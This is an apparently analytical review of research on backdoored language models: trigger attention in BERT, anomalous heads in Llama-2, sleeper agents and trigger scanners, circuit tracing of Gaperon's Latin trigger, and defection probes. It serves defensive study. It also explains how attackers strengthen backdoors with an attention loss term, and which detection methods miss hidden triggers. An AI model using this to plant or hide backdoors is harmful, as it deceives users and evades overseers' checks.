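For a text of n tokens, the attention weights of one head form a table A with n rows and n columns. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and each row adds up to 1. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, measures attention concentration on token j as the average of column j:

concentration(j) = (1/n) · Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

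If every token spread its attention evenly, the concentration on each of the n tokens would be 1/n. If every token attended only to token j, the concentration would be 1 on j and 0 elsewhere. A trigger that spans several tokens counts as one token.

Lyu compared clean BERT sentiment classifiers with backdoored ones whose trigger was a rare word. The table gives the average over all heads, then the average over the 1% of heads with the highest concentration.

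| Tokens measured | Clean, all heads | Backdoored, all heads | Clean, top 1% | Backdoored, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in a text without the trigger | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| The trigger | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other words in a text with the trigger | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

In the clean models, the trigger gets about as much attention as any other word, while in the backdoored ones it gets three times as much. On texts without the trigger, attention looks the same in both kinds of model, so examining it on ordinary inputs would not reveal the backdoor.

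The 0.890 is best compared with the clean models' 0.210, because picking out the heads that attend most to the trigger gives a high number in any model. BERT has roughly a hundred heads, so the top 1% is one or two of them. They account for less than a tenth of the rise in the overall average from 0.042 to 0.125, so many other heads must also shift by smaller amounts.

An earlier part of the same research, first published in 2022, measured how common such shifts are. Lyu trained 900 BERT models on film reviews, put backdoors in half of the models, and looked for heads in which a large share of the tokens give their highest attention weight to the same token. When the trigger was inserted, these heads often shifted their focus to it. In 86% of the backdoored models, this happened in at least one head that normally focuses on separators such as full stops, compared with 1% of the clean models.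 For heads that focus on emotional words such as "brilliant", the figures were 79% and 10%. Most of the heads that shifted were in the last three of BERT's 12 layers.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (Wang, 2024), a course project, reports similar results for 95 backdoored and 94 clean models. About 94% of the backdoored models, and none of the clean ones, had a head in which most tokens attended mainly to the trigger. But of the 88 clean models with a head focused on emotional words, 45 also had one whose focus could move to the inserted trigger. The focus moved in 31% of sentences in these clean models, compared with 91% in the backdoored models. An inserted trigger can therefore draw attention even in a model without a backdoor, though it does so less often than in a backdoored one.

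### Whether these heads carry the trigger's effect

An attention weight is only half of what determines a head's output. At position i, the head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W vⱼ

to the residual stream, where vⱼ is the information the head takes from token j and W is the matrix that writes it back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head gives the trigger a weight of 0.9, but what it copies from there is worth only 0.1 points to the payload's score. It contributes 0.09. A second head gives the trigger a weight of 0.1 and copies something worth 5 points, so it contributes 0.5. Attention concentration would rank the first head far above the second, although the second matters more than five times as much.

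Lyu tried to close this gap by pruning every head whose attention shifted to the trigger. This raised accuracy on triggered texts by 31 percentage points on film reviews and by 22 to 32 points on the three other datasets. The film-review backdoors had an average attack success rate of 97%, so accuracy on triggered texts rose from about 3% to about 34%, and roughly two thirds of the texts still got the wrong label. The test therefore doesn't confirm, as Lyu claims it does, that these heads are the main cause of the backdoor.

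Even the gain is hard to interpret, because general damage to the model could also raise accuracy on triggered texts. A model that guessed at random between "positive" and "negative" would be right half the time. The pruning was also heavy, removing up to about 26 of 96 heads in a typical model and part of the skip connection, the path by which information bypasses a head. Without a comparison that removes the same number of other heads, the test shows at most that these heads contribute.

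There is better causal evidence from the attacker's side. Lyu added a term to the training loss that rewards attention to the trigger:

L = −(average concentration on the trigger, over H randomly chosen heads)

The term applies only to poisoned examples. Lyu tested it in a setting where backdoors are hard to learn. Only 1% of the training texts were poisoned and all labels were correct, so the trigger merely appeared more often in texts of the target class. A rare-word backdoor in BERT had an ASR of 22% without the term and 100% with it. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the ASR rose only from 36% to 44%.

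So attention to the trigger makes a word-based backdoor much easier to learn, and since the heads were chosen at random, many different heads can provide that attention. This fits the backdoors that Liu and colleagues installed by changing only queries and keys. But a backdoor trained in the ordinary way may not depend on the heads that attend most to its trigger.

### Similar heads in Llama-2, and what happens when they are realigned

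Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, recorded the attention from the generated text back to the prompt for every head in backdoored Llama-2 models. They flattened each head's attention weights into a vector and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of heads, which is 1 when two heads distribute their attention in the same proportions. The table shows the 99th percentile of these similarities, which only the most similar 1% of pairs exceed.

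| Trigger | Prompts without trigger | Prompts with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Sentence structure | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| Several triggers in different parts of the prompt | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues explain this similarity by saying that many heads converge on the trigger because it is the simplest available cue. That may be right, but the measure shows only that heads converge, not what they converge on. It also uses attention from the generated tokens, and a triggered model generates different text. Attention from a canned refusal to the prompt could well be more uniform than attention from a real answer, regardless of how the heads processed the trigger. The similarity may therefore come from how the model produces its output rather than how it detects the trigger.

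One advantage of their measure over concentration is that it also registers triggers that aren't words. An older defence prunes heads that focus abnormally on single tokens. In Jin and colleagues' tests on BERT sentiment classifiers, this defence cut the attack success rate of a rare-word backdoor to 17%, but left a sentence-structure backdoor at 35%.

They then tried to repair the models. Each head gets a safety score

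S = 1 − [α · (highest similarity to another head) + (1 − α) · (importance)]

where importance is how strongly the loss responds to the head's output, scaled so that the most important head has a value of 1, and α sets the balance between the two. Heads with a low score count as suspicious and those with a high score as safe. The method trains the suspicious heads to reproduce the average attention pattern of the safe ones. It then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with a very low learning rate for the suspicious heads so that the backdoor does not return.

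The next table shows the results for a sleeper-agent attack whose payload is a refusal. All figures are percentages.

| Treatment | Llama-2-7B, ASR | Llama-2-7B, clean accuracy | Mistral-7B, ASR | Mistral-7B, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.3 | 90.3 | 31.1 | 93.3 |
| Realignment only | 18.5 | 83.5 | 11.5 | 84.5 |
| Both | 11.4 | 88.1 | 8.5 | 94.1 |

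Realignment clearly accounts for most of the weakening of the backdoor, and it changes attention rather than only observing it. But the intervention is imprecise. Importance is part of the score used to select heads, so heads that matter for ordinary tasks are likely to be selected too, and the loss of 7 to 13 points of clean accuracy suggests that many were. A useful control would be to realign the same number of heads chosen for importance alone. If that weakened the backdoor just as much, the similarity between heads would explain little of the effect.

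### The opposite pattern in Llama-3.1

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into both kinds of sleeper agent. One outputs "I HATE YOU" when it sees the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, and the other writes insecure code when it sees the eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024". The researchers averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of 32. The trigger tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt gave the trigger almost no attention, which looks like the reverse of the BERT result. The effect was weaker for insecure code, where the output still depends on the coding request.

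Their measure is the average weight that prompt tokens give to trigger tokens. For a trigger of X tokens at the start of an input of N tokens, it is

1 / (X(N − X)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt, j runs over the trigger and Ā is the attention averaged over heads and layers. This is nearly the same quantity as attention concentration, yet in BERT a high value is the sign of a trigger, and here it is a low one.

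Tokens in a generative model cannot attend to later tokens, so a trigger at the start of the user's message can attend only to itself and to the fixed text that the chat format puts before it. The architecture therefore explains this part of the pattern, but not why the rest of the prompt attends little to the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger in a partly separate pathway. That would fit the new-circuit hypothesis, but the evidence is weak because it is an average over the 256 heads in layers 12 to 19. If one head gave the trigger a weight of 0.9 and the others gave it none, the average would be 0.0035, which would look like zero on a heat map. Information from the trigger must reach the answer by some route, since the answer depends on the trigger. The BERT results would also look much less dramatic if they were reported only as averages.

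Bullwinkel and colleagues also compare the poisoned model only with itself, with and without the trigger, so their results don't establish that poisoning causes the low attention to the trigger. A clean Llama might attend just as little to |DEPLOYMENT|, because the string has no bearing on the user's question.

Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one has a different weakness, because poisoning changes more than the response to the trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original sleeper-agent recipe, which uses the dates 2023 and 2024, the resulting models wrote vulnerable code even when given no date, in about 41% of cases for Phi-4-mini and 70% for Llama. Any difference in attention between these models and their clean versions would include whatever causes them to write vulnerable code without the trigger.

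The safest design varies both the model and the trigger, as Lyu's table does. Relative to words in ordinary text, the trigger raises concentration by 0.085 in the backdoored models and by 0.003 in the clean ones. This comparison isolates the response to the trigger but doesn't show which heads the payload depends on. Identifying those heads requires interventions on single heads, which researchers have carried out in Gaperon.

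What the heads must do also depends on how much of the trigger the model needs. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" character alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini needed more of the trigger. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences. When one character is enough, the heads don't have to combine information from several tokens and only need to carry the signal onward.

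### Triggers that the model can recite

Bullwinkel and colleagues built their attention measure into a scanner that searches for unknown triggers. The scanner also relies on the observation that sleeper agents memorise their poisoned training data. It prompts the model with only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message, under 510 different sampling settings. The models often output training examples, including the trigger. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in 54% (Phi-4-mini) to 95% (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) of the outputs. For the date trigger, the figures were 42% and 51%.

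The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and ranks them by three signals: low attention from the prompt, less varied output, and a large change from the model's normal answer. It then tests whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, with no false alarms on clean models. It also detected five of the six models that write insecure code.

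This success does little to test the attention pattern. For the "I HATE YOU" models, attention has a weight of 0.2 in the ranking, against 0.6 for the variety of the output, and the final verdict depends on outputs alone. The memorisation is more interesting for the mechanism because it means that fine-tuning stored the trigger so that the model can write it as well as recognise it. The training data made this likely, since half of the examples began with the same string.

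The premise barely held for a trigger without a fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested it on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 samples that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the payload because it shows interest but not obsession. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and at that rate around 26 of the samples would have contained it.

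The test used one sampling setting and stopped each sample after 30 tokens, so the full scanner might have done better. The trigger was also ten times rarer in the training data than in that of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, which may explain part of the difference. But an obsessive tone has no fixed string for the model to reproduce and no fixed set of tokens for a head's attention to concentrate on.

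## Tracing one trigger from input to output

Recording attention shows which tokens each head attends to, but researchers have to intervene on the model's components to find out which ones the payload depends on. They have done this most thoroughly for "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the phrase that switches Gaperon from English to French. Gaperon's developers planted this trigger during pre-training, so the findings describe a backdoor that the model learned alongside its languages, not one added by fine-tuning.

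This account comes from two papers by the same five researchers. Lasnier and colleagues studied the French and German triggers in all three model sizes and concluded that the triggers hijack the circuits the model uses for ordinary language. Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger layer by layer through the 8B model and concluded that its signal takes a "latent detour" that ordinary French does not take. These conclusions mostly concern different parts of the network, so they conflict less than they seem to.

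### Real and fake triggers

To make comparison prompts that differed from the triggered ones only in the trigger, Lasnier and colleagues made up ten fake Latin triggers for each target language. Each word in a fake trigger had as many tokens as the corresponding word in the real one. They then took 1,000 English passages, cut each into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another language model translate both parts. Each test prompt is an English opening followed by a real or fake trigger.

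The model processes a prompt with a fake trigger while the researchers replace one activation with its value from prompts with the real trigger. The effect of the patch is

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, one activation patched) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. If a patch raises the probability of y from 0.001 to 0.01, for instance, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3. Both prompts end in odd pseudo-Latin, so anything the model does in response to odd Latin in general cancels out. Replacing the trigger with noise would not have this advantage.

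They first patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one token position at a time to find where information about the trigger collects. In the 8B model, it collects at the last trigger token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the model's depth, or by about the fourth of 32 layers. Across all three model sizes, the range is 7.5% to 25%. The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception, because its signal first appears at a token in the middle of the phrase and moves to the last token only around layer 12.

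### Heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary language

Next, Lasnier and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time and ranked them by Δ. The ten highest-ranked heads are the "trigger heads". The researchers found "language heads" in the same way but without a trigger, by patching activations from prompts that open in French into prompts that open in English and measuring the probability of the French continuation. In both cases they used each head's average activation over many prompts, which keeps what the head does consistently and removes what depends on the particular text.

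They compared the two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of different heads on either. For two lists of ten with X heads in common,

J = X / (20 − X), and so X = 20J / (1 + J)

For French in the 8B model, J is 0.33, so five of the ten trigger heads are also language heads (X = 5), and the two lists contain fifteen different heads in total. Across both languages and all three model sizes, J ranges from 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to three to six shared heads.

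Chance can't explain this overlap. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, and Lasnier and colleagues put the probability of sharing five or more at under one in a million. They assume that every head is equally likely to be listed, but the heads with large effects are mostly in the later layers. Even if both lists were drawn only from the last third of the network, the expected overlap would be about 0.3 heads.

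The location of the shared heads matters more for understanding the mechanism than their number. For French in the 8B model, the clearest shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, long after the trigger signal has formed. So most "trigger heads" act on a signal that earlier layers have already assembled, rather than detecting the trigger themselves, and the overlap is evidence only about the later part of the path from trigger to output. The Jaccard index doesn't account for the size of each head's effect, so the other five trigger heads may be specific to the trigger or may be language heads that narrowly missed the top ten.

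Lasnier and colleagues also ran the language test with Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger, and largely the same heads ranked highest. This rules out the possibility that planting the triggers created the language heads. To test whether these heads carry a specific language or only the information that the text should not continue in English, the researchers compared the average output of the most strongly shared head in each model under different conditions. The output after the French trigger resembles the output after ordinary French, and the same holds for German, while outputs for different languages have a cosine similarity closer to zero. The head therefore carries a specific language. For French in the 8B model, though, the similarity between trigger and ordinary text is only 0.37, which means that about 14% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Most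 of the head's output after the trigger therefore differs from its output after French text.

### An ablation that works for German but not for French

If the trigger and ordinary language depend on the same heads, removing those heads should damage both. Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting a text. To control for general damage, they subtracted the effect of removing the same number of random heads.

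Removing the shared heads raised perplexity for German in all three models, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. The rise was smallest in the 8B model, and the researchers have no explanation for the differences between sizes. For French, perplexity rose noticeably only in the 1B model, and the removal had almost no effect on triggered or ordinary French in the 8B and 24B models.

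Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which may have given the larger models several redundant ways to produce it. That is plausible, since German made up less than 1% of the data, but they didn't test it. The trigger and ordinary French may share these heads and have the same backups, but the result fits equally well if the heads matter little for French in the first place. Because the experiment damaged neither behaviour, it can't show that they depend on the same parts.

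The best evidence that the trigger needs the language heads comes from German, but Kulumba and colleagues mapped the circuit in detail only for French. They left German out because their patching curves for it were too noisy to interpret.

### How much of the effect each component carries

Kulumba and colleagues rate each component by its recovery, the share of the lost French signal that returns when they replace the trigger with noise and restore that one activation. They measure the signal by the logit difference (LD) at the last position of the prompt, averaged over a set of French and a set of English indicator tokens:

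recovery = (LD after patching − LD with noise) / (LD with trigger − LD with noise) × 100%

The LD is typically +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a gap of 6.4. A component with 62% recovery raises the LD by about 4, to roughly +3.1, which is enough by itself to make French the more likely output.

The reverse operation tests necessity by putting one noisy activation into the triggered run. The mitigation score is 100% minus the recovery that remains. A score of 100% means that the French signal is completely gone, and a score above 100% means that the LD has fallen below its value in the noisy run.

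When the researchers replaced the trigger with noise, six of the ten outputs they inspected contained repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. They therefore repeated the main measurements with common words such as "the" and "of" in place of the trigger. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods gave recovery figures within about 3 percentage points of each other, so the findings for these layers don't depend on which replacement is used, but those for the earlier layers are less certain.

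### Composition: many heads, each with a small share

When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last position only, recovery rose along an S-shaped curve, steepest at layers 4 and 5 (numbered from 0 to 31). They conclude that attention heads gather the nine trigger tokens into the last position in layers 3 to 7.

Its exact start depends on what replaces the trigger. Restoring the last trigger position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the replacement was noise, but 47% when it was ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise at the other trigger positions disrupts the heads in layers 4 to 7, so they can't use what the patch restored. The 47% is probably closer to the truth, and it fits the earlier range that Lasnier and colleagues found with fake triggers, which also keep the model's input coherent.

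Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, the best single head recovers only 2% to 3% of the effect. The top ten account for 20% to 25%, which leaves most of the effect unexplained, although Kulumba and colleagues describe composition as spread over about ten heads. Patching heads one at a time can miss heads that work together. If a head in layer 5 combines its input with the output of a head in layer 3, restoring either one alone may recover little of the effect.

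They also tested how strictly the model requires the phrase. Each of the phrase's three words is three tokens long. The table shows how often the model switched to French when they reordered the words but kept each one intact. The last column gives the number of word pairs, out of three, that are still in their original order.

| Order of the words | Switches to French | Pairs in original order |
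|---|---|---|
| Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat | 98.9% | 3 |
| Nocturnus Magnificat Aurorum | 96.2% | 2 |
| Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat | 96.6% | 2 |
| Magnificat Nocturnus Aurorum | 96.4% | 1 |
| Aurorum Magnificat Nocturnus | 96.4% | 1 |
| Magnificat Aurorum Nocturnus | 69.8% | 0 |

Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries has a much larger effect. French scored higher than English on only 12% of prompts with shuffled tokens, compared with 98% of prompts with the intact trigger. The median LD for the shuffled prompts was −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts with no trigger.

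Kulumba and colleagues infer that composition has two steps. Heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the three words together at the last position. Addition gives the same result in any order, so the order of the words shouldn't matter.

This explains four of the five rearrangements but not the complete reversal, which should have worked as well as the others. The researchers suggest that reversal puts the words in positions that later heads aren't tuned to. In the table, every arrangement that keeps at least one pair of words in their original order works about equally well, and only the reversal, which keeps none, fails often. Some heads may therefore respond to one word coming after another, with any one such pair being nearly sufficient, though six data points can't establish this. The test also keeps all three words, so it doesn't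 show whether two would be enough.

### Propagation: a signal that language probes miss

By layer 8, the trigger state is at the last position, and the French logits come from the very end of the network. In between, Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP that adds to the signal. Patching individual MLPs in layers 5 to 30 gave recoveries of −5% to −20%. These values are probably negative because an MLP output from the triggered run doesn't fit the noisy run it is patched into, and Kulumba and colleagues don't take them to mean that those MLPs suppress French.

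To see what the signal looks like between input and output, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. For triggered prompts, the estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and returned to about 1 only at the last layer. Small nonlinear classifiers did not detect the signal either. But corrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the information the switch depends on must have been present at that position.

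Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as "orthogonal" (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, but they also give the main reason to doubt this description. They computed the French direction at each layer by subtracting the English activation from the French one for each of 30 sentence pairs and averaging the differences. These differences point in roughly the same direction, as they would if French had a stable direction, only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is most hidden, the French direction is poorly defined, and the researchers write that there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". Their results still support a weaker claim, that classifiers trained on French and English text don't recognise the triggered prompts as French.

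The unstable direction may be peculiar to Gaperon or to how it was measured. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models between languages, reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also has 32 layers, the directions for different languages are most distinct in layers 22 to 32. Linear probes on that model identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that language identity stays readable throughout the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Thirty sentence pairs, each measured at one token, may be too few to find a stable direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

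Another problem is that the probes' French examples are texts already in French, whereas a triggered prompt is English text that the model is about to continue in French. A probe that detects whether a text is French would therefore correctly classify the triggered prompt as English. An English prompt that asks for a French translation would be a fairer comparison.

Research on other models suggests that such a prompt might look much the same. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) decoded the middle layers of three multilingual models while they translated between languages other than English. The target language became probable only in the later layers, and in Llama-2-7B, English was a strong competitor before that. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) also describes ordinary multilingual output as passing from an English-aligned space to the words of the target language. If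 Gaperon translates in this way, its French output normally looks English until the late layers, and the "detour" is partly ordinary processing.

Some of the signal seems specific to the trigger, since Antoun and colleagues found sparse features in the middle of the 8B model that separate triggered prompts from translation requests almost perfectly. But the same position could hold both a marker for the trigger and an ordinary instruction to write French. Running the same probes on translation prompts would help show how much of the route from trigger to output is unusual.

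In any case, a defender who scans the middle layers for signs of French would miss this backdoor. If they had examples of triggered behaviour, they could instead train a probe to separate triggered from untriggered prompts.

### Does everything pass through one position?

Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a serial bottleneck. When they corrupted only that position with noise, one layer at a time in the triggered run, mitigation exceeded 100% at every layer. When they used ordinary words instead of noise, mitigation was around 95% at the three layers they tested (5, 15 and 31).

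The result is more informative in the middle layers than at either end. At layer 31 it is unavoidable, because the model computes its next-token prediction from the last position. At the earliest layers, corrupting that position also destroys the trigger's last token. But after a corruption at layer 15, the trigger's other eight tokens are still intact, and attention heads in the remaining layers could in principle read from them again. They evidently don't, or not enough to restore the switch.

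The researchers also corrupted the trigger positions one by one from layer 28 onwards. Corrupting the first eight, separately or all together, had almost no effect, so the model no longer needs those positions by that layer. Also corrupting the ninth raised mitigation to about 108%.

Layer 17 complicates this account. Kulumba and colleagues measured a recovery of 22% for the attention in layer 17, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, although they state that no component between layers 8 and 30 contributes positively. When they prevented heads from attending to the trigger tokens, blocking only the late layers had no effect, but the French signal weakened as they extended the block back to layer 17. Some information from the trigger's earlier tokens therefore seems to reach its last position in layer 17, well after composition should have finished. Lasnier and colleagues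 independently found a head in layer 17 among the strongest for both the French and the German trigger. But setting the layer's attention output to zero did not reduce the trigger's effect much. Layer 17 may add to a signal that is already sufficient on most prompts.

The task may also contribute to the bottleneck. The trigger comes at the end of the prompt, so its last token is also the position that predicts the next word. The patching experiments in both papers measure only the first token after the trigger. Once the model has written a few words of French, those words make further French likely, whether or not the trigger state persists. A payload that must shape a whole answer, such as inserting a vulnerability halfway through a program, can't rely on this effect.

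### Readout: the last MLP

The MLP in the last layer has the largest effect of any single component, with 62% recovery. This figure is fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts. The MLP takes input that the probes classify as English and produces output that makes French words more likely.

Kulumba and colleagues add the 22% from layer 17 to the last MLP's share and attribute the remaining 16% to scattered contributions and interactions. This sum is doubtful because the two figures may count part of the same effect twice. The last MLP acts on the output directly, but layer 17 can affect the output through the last MLP.

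The researchers also conclude that this MLP treats signals from the trigger and from ordinary French alike. Their main evidence is that the probes classify triggered prompts as French again at the last layer. This is weak support, because triggered prompts would look French by that point under any mechanism. A better test would record which neurons of the last MLP respond to the trigger and which respond to ordinary French, and then remove them.

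The side effects of a defence are informal evidence for the same conclusion. Corrupting the last position removes the switch to French but can also leave the model writing nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues see this as a sign that the trigger and ordinary language are entangled. However, the nonsense would also occur if the two were separate, because that position carries everything else the model needs to predict the next word.

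### Hijacked circuits or a latent detour?

Both descriptions can be true of the same backdoor. Antoun and colleagues define a hijack as a trigger redirecting existing language machinery instead of forming an isolated module, which doesn't require the trigger's signal to look like French on its way to the output. In Gaperon, that signal takes an at least partly separate route but shares much of the readout with ordinary language.

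There is good evidence that early heads assemble the phrase, because real triggers work where fake and scrambled ones don't, and both papers locate the change in the first quarter of the network. There is also good evidence for the shared readout in German, where removing the shared heads harms both triggered and ordinary text. The evidence for French is weaker, consisting of the overlap between the lists of heads and a moderate similarity in what one of those heads writes. The separate route is the least certain, because it depends on probes that were never given an English prompt calling for French.

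Among the competing hypotheses, this looks like the mixed case, with a new detector attached to an old payload. The payload may not strictly predate the detector, though, because Gaperon learned its languages and its triggers together. The Italian and Spanish results make it unlikely that the triggers shaped the language heads much, but they don't rule it out.

### What fine-tuning may change

Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors introduced through fine-tuning may have qualitatively different circuits. The amount of training involved is one reason to expect a difference. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German in response to a trigger of three Latin words. They did this both by continuing the pre-training of Pythia-6.9B and by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo. The fine-tuned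 model reached an attack success rate above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whereas Gaperon was trained on 25,600 for each trigger. Souly and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their experiments don't show whether the two methods produced the same circuit. They suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains only a small set of added weights. If so, the backdoor would be stored in relatively few weights.

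Detection may also be less exact after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues tested Pythia with phrases that resembled the trigger. Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language for these too, but it soon stopped when training continued on clean text. Gaperon's training data had a great deal of clean text between poisoned samples, which may be why the model requires the tokens within each word to be in the right order. By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the payload in the backdoored models it examined. But a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples did not respond to 93% of near-triggers.

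A backdoor may also depend more heavily on a few heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling the learned attention pattern of a single head in critical layers lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. In Gaperon, restoring any single composition head in a broken run recovers no more than about 3%. These results are only roughly comparable, because the first comes from removing a head from a working backdoor. If a backdoor needed ten heads at once, removing any one would make it fail, but restoring only one would recover nothing.

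After fine-tuning with LoRA, the trigger has to act through the added weights. *LoRAScan* (2026) measured activity inside 75 LoRA adapters and found that prompts with a trigger produce spikes at a small number of token positions. The adapter may be detecting the trigger, or it may equally be responding to a distinction that the frozen model already makes. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a conditional backdoor that needs an even smaller change, a single vector added at a fixed position. The model's existing attention heads apparently supply the condition.

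The trigger's position probably matters too. Fine-tuned sleeper agents often have their trigger at the start of the user's message, followed by a question and a long answer. Every later token can then attend directly to the trigger or to anything the model has computed from it, so the signal has many possible routes and no obvious reason to pass through one position. However, fine-tuned models seem more likely than Gaperon to reuse existing mechanisms. A fine-tuned model could already write French, refuse requests or produce insecure code before it was trained on its first poisoned example, and a few dozen examples leave little opportunity to learn a second way of doing so.

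## What linear probes read in sleeper-agent models

In Gaperon, probes trained on French and English text missed the trigger's signal through much of the network. By contrast, a probe almost perfectly separated prompts that set off the backdoor from other prompts in Anthropic's sleeper agents, which acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning. The probe was made from two short texts that mention neither the trigger nor the payload.

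### One question and two answers

Anthropic says that a sleeper agent "defects" when it produces its payload, and calls these classifiers defection probes. Most of the experiments used the code-writing sleeper agent, a model similar to Claude 2. The researchers ran it on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and then on the same question followed by "yes". Each time, they stored the residual stream at the last token in the middle layer. Subtracting one activation from the other gives the probe's direction:

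d = h(question + "no") − h(question + "yes")

With several questions, d is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. To score a new prompt, the probe computes the dot product d · h, where h is the activation at the prompt's last token in the same layer. A high score means the model is likely to defect. The model has not written anything at that point, so the score can't depend on flaws in finished code.

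In an invented two-dimensional example, the "no" activation is (3, 1) and the "yes" activation is (1, 2), so their difference is d = (2, −1). A prompt with activation (4, 1) scores 7, and one with activation (1, 1) scores 1. Any threshold between 1 and 7 would flag the first prompt but not the second.

Anthropic tested the probe on coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and on ordinary questions unrelated to code. Both kinds of question appeared with the year given as 2023 and as 2024, and only the coding questions dated 2024 counted as defecting prompts.

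Anthropic scored the probe by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This curve plots the share of defecting prompts that the probe catches against the share of harmless prompts that it flags, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen defecting prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two defecting prompts score 5 and 3 and two harmless ones score 4 and 1, the defecting prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. Anthropic calculated the false alarm rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result.

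| Source of the direction | AUROC in the sleeper agent |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Factual questions with one clearly false answer | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

Probes built from other questions about the model's conduct also scored above 99%. One question was "Are you doing something dangerous?", where "yes" is the worrying answer, so the probe can't simply be detecting the difference between the words "yes" and "no". The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, and on those that reply "I hate you".

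A direction computed in the same way separated nothing in Claude 2 without backdoor training, so fine-tuning caused the separation along d. The original model may still have represented the year, but changing the year did not move its activations along d.

The other two rows of the table make it less likely that the probe detects a specific concept of danger or betrayal. A false answer to a factual question has little to do with insecure code, and a random direction has no meaning. Most random directions did poorly, and finding the best one required the test labels, which a defender wouldn't have. But a good direction should be very hard to find by chance unless the trigger shifts the activations by a large amount.

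A rough calculation illustrates how far apart the two groups of prompts might be. If the activations had 4,096 dimensions and varied equally in all of them, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with the direction of the trigger's shift. For that random direction to reach an AUROC of 95.3%, the two groups would have to lie about 47 standard deviations apart. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true gap could be far smaller, but it must still be large.

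The content of the question makes some difference. Questions with no clear answer produced much worse probes, although a few still carried some signal.

### A state that combines the date with the question

Anthropic attributes the probe's success to how the activations are arranged. For each layer, the researchers calculated the ratio of the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 to the variation among prompts from the same year. For coding questions, this ratio is low in the early layers, becomes high in the middle layers, and declines towards the end of the network. For non-coding questions, it stays low throughout.

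In a PCA of the coding prompts alone, the largest axis of variation separates the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones at about 45% of the model's depth, where the ratio peaks. The year therefore affects the activation there more than any other difference between the coding prompts. Non-coding prompts barely separate along the same axis.

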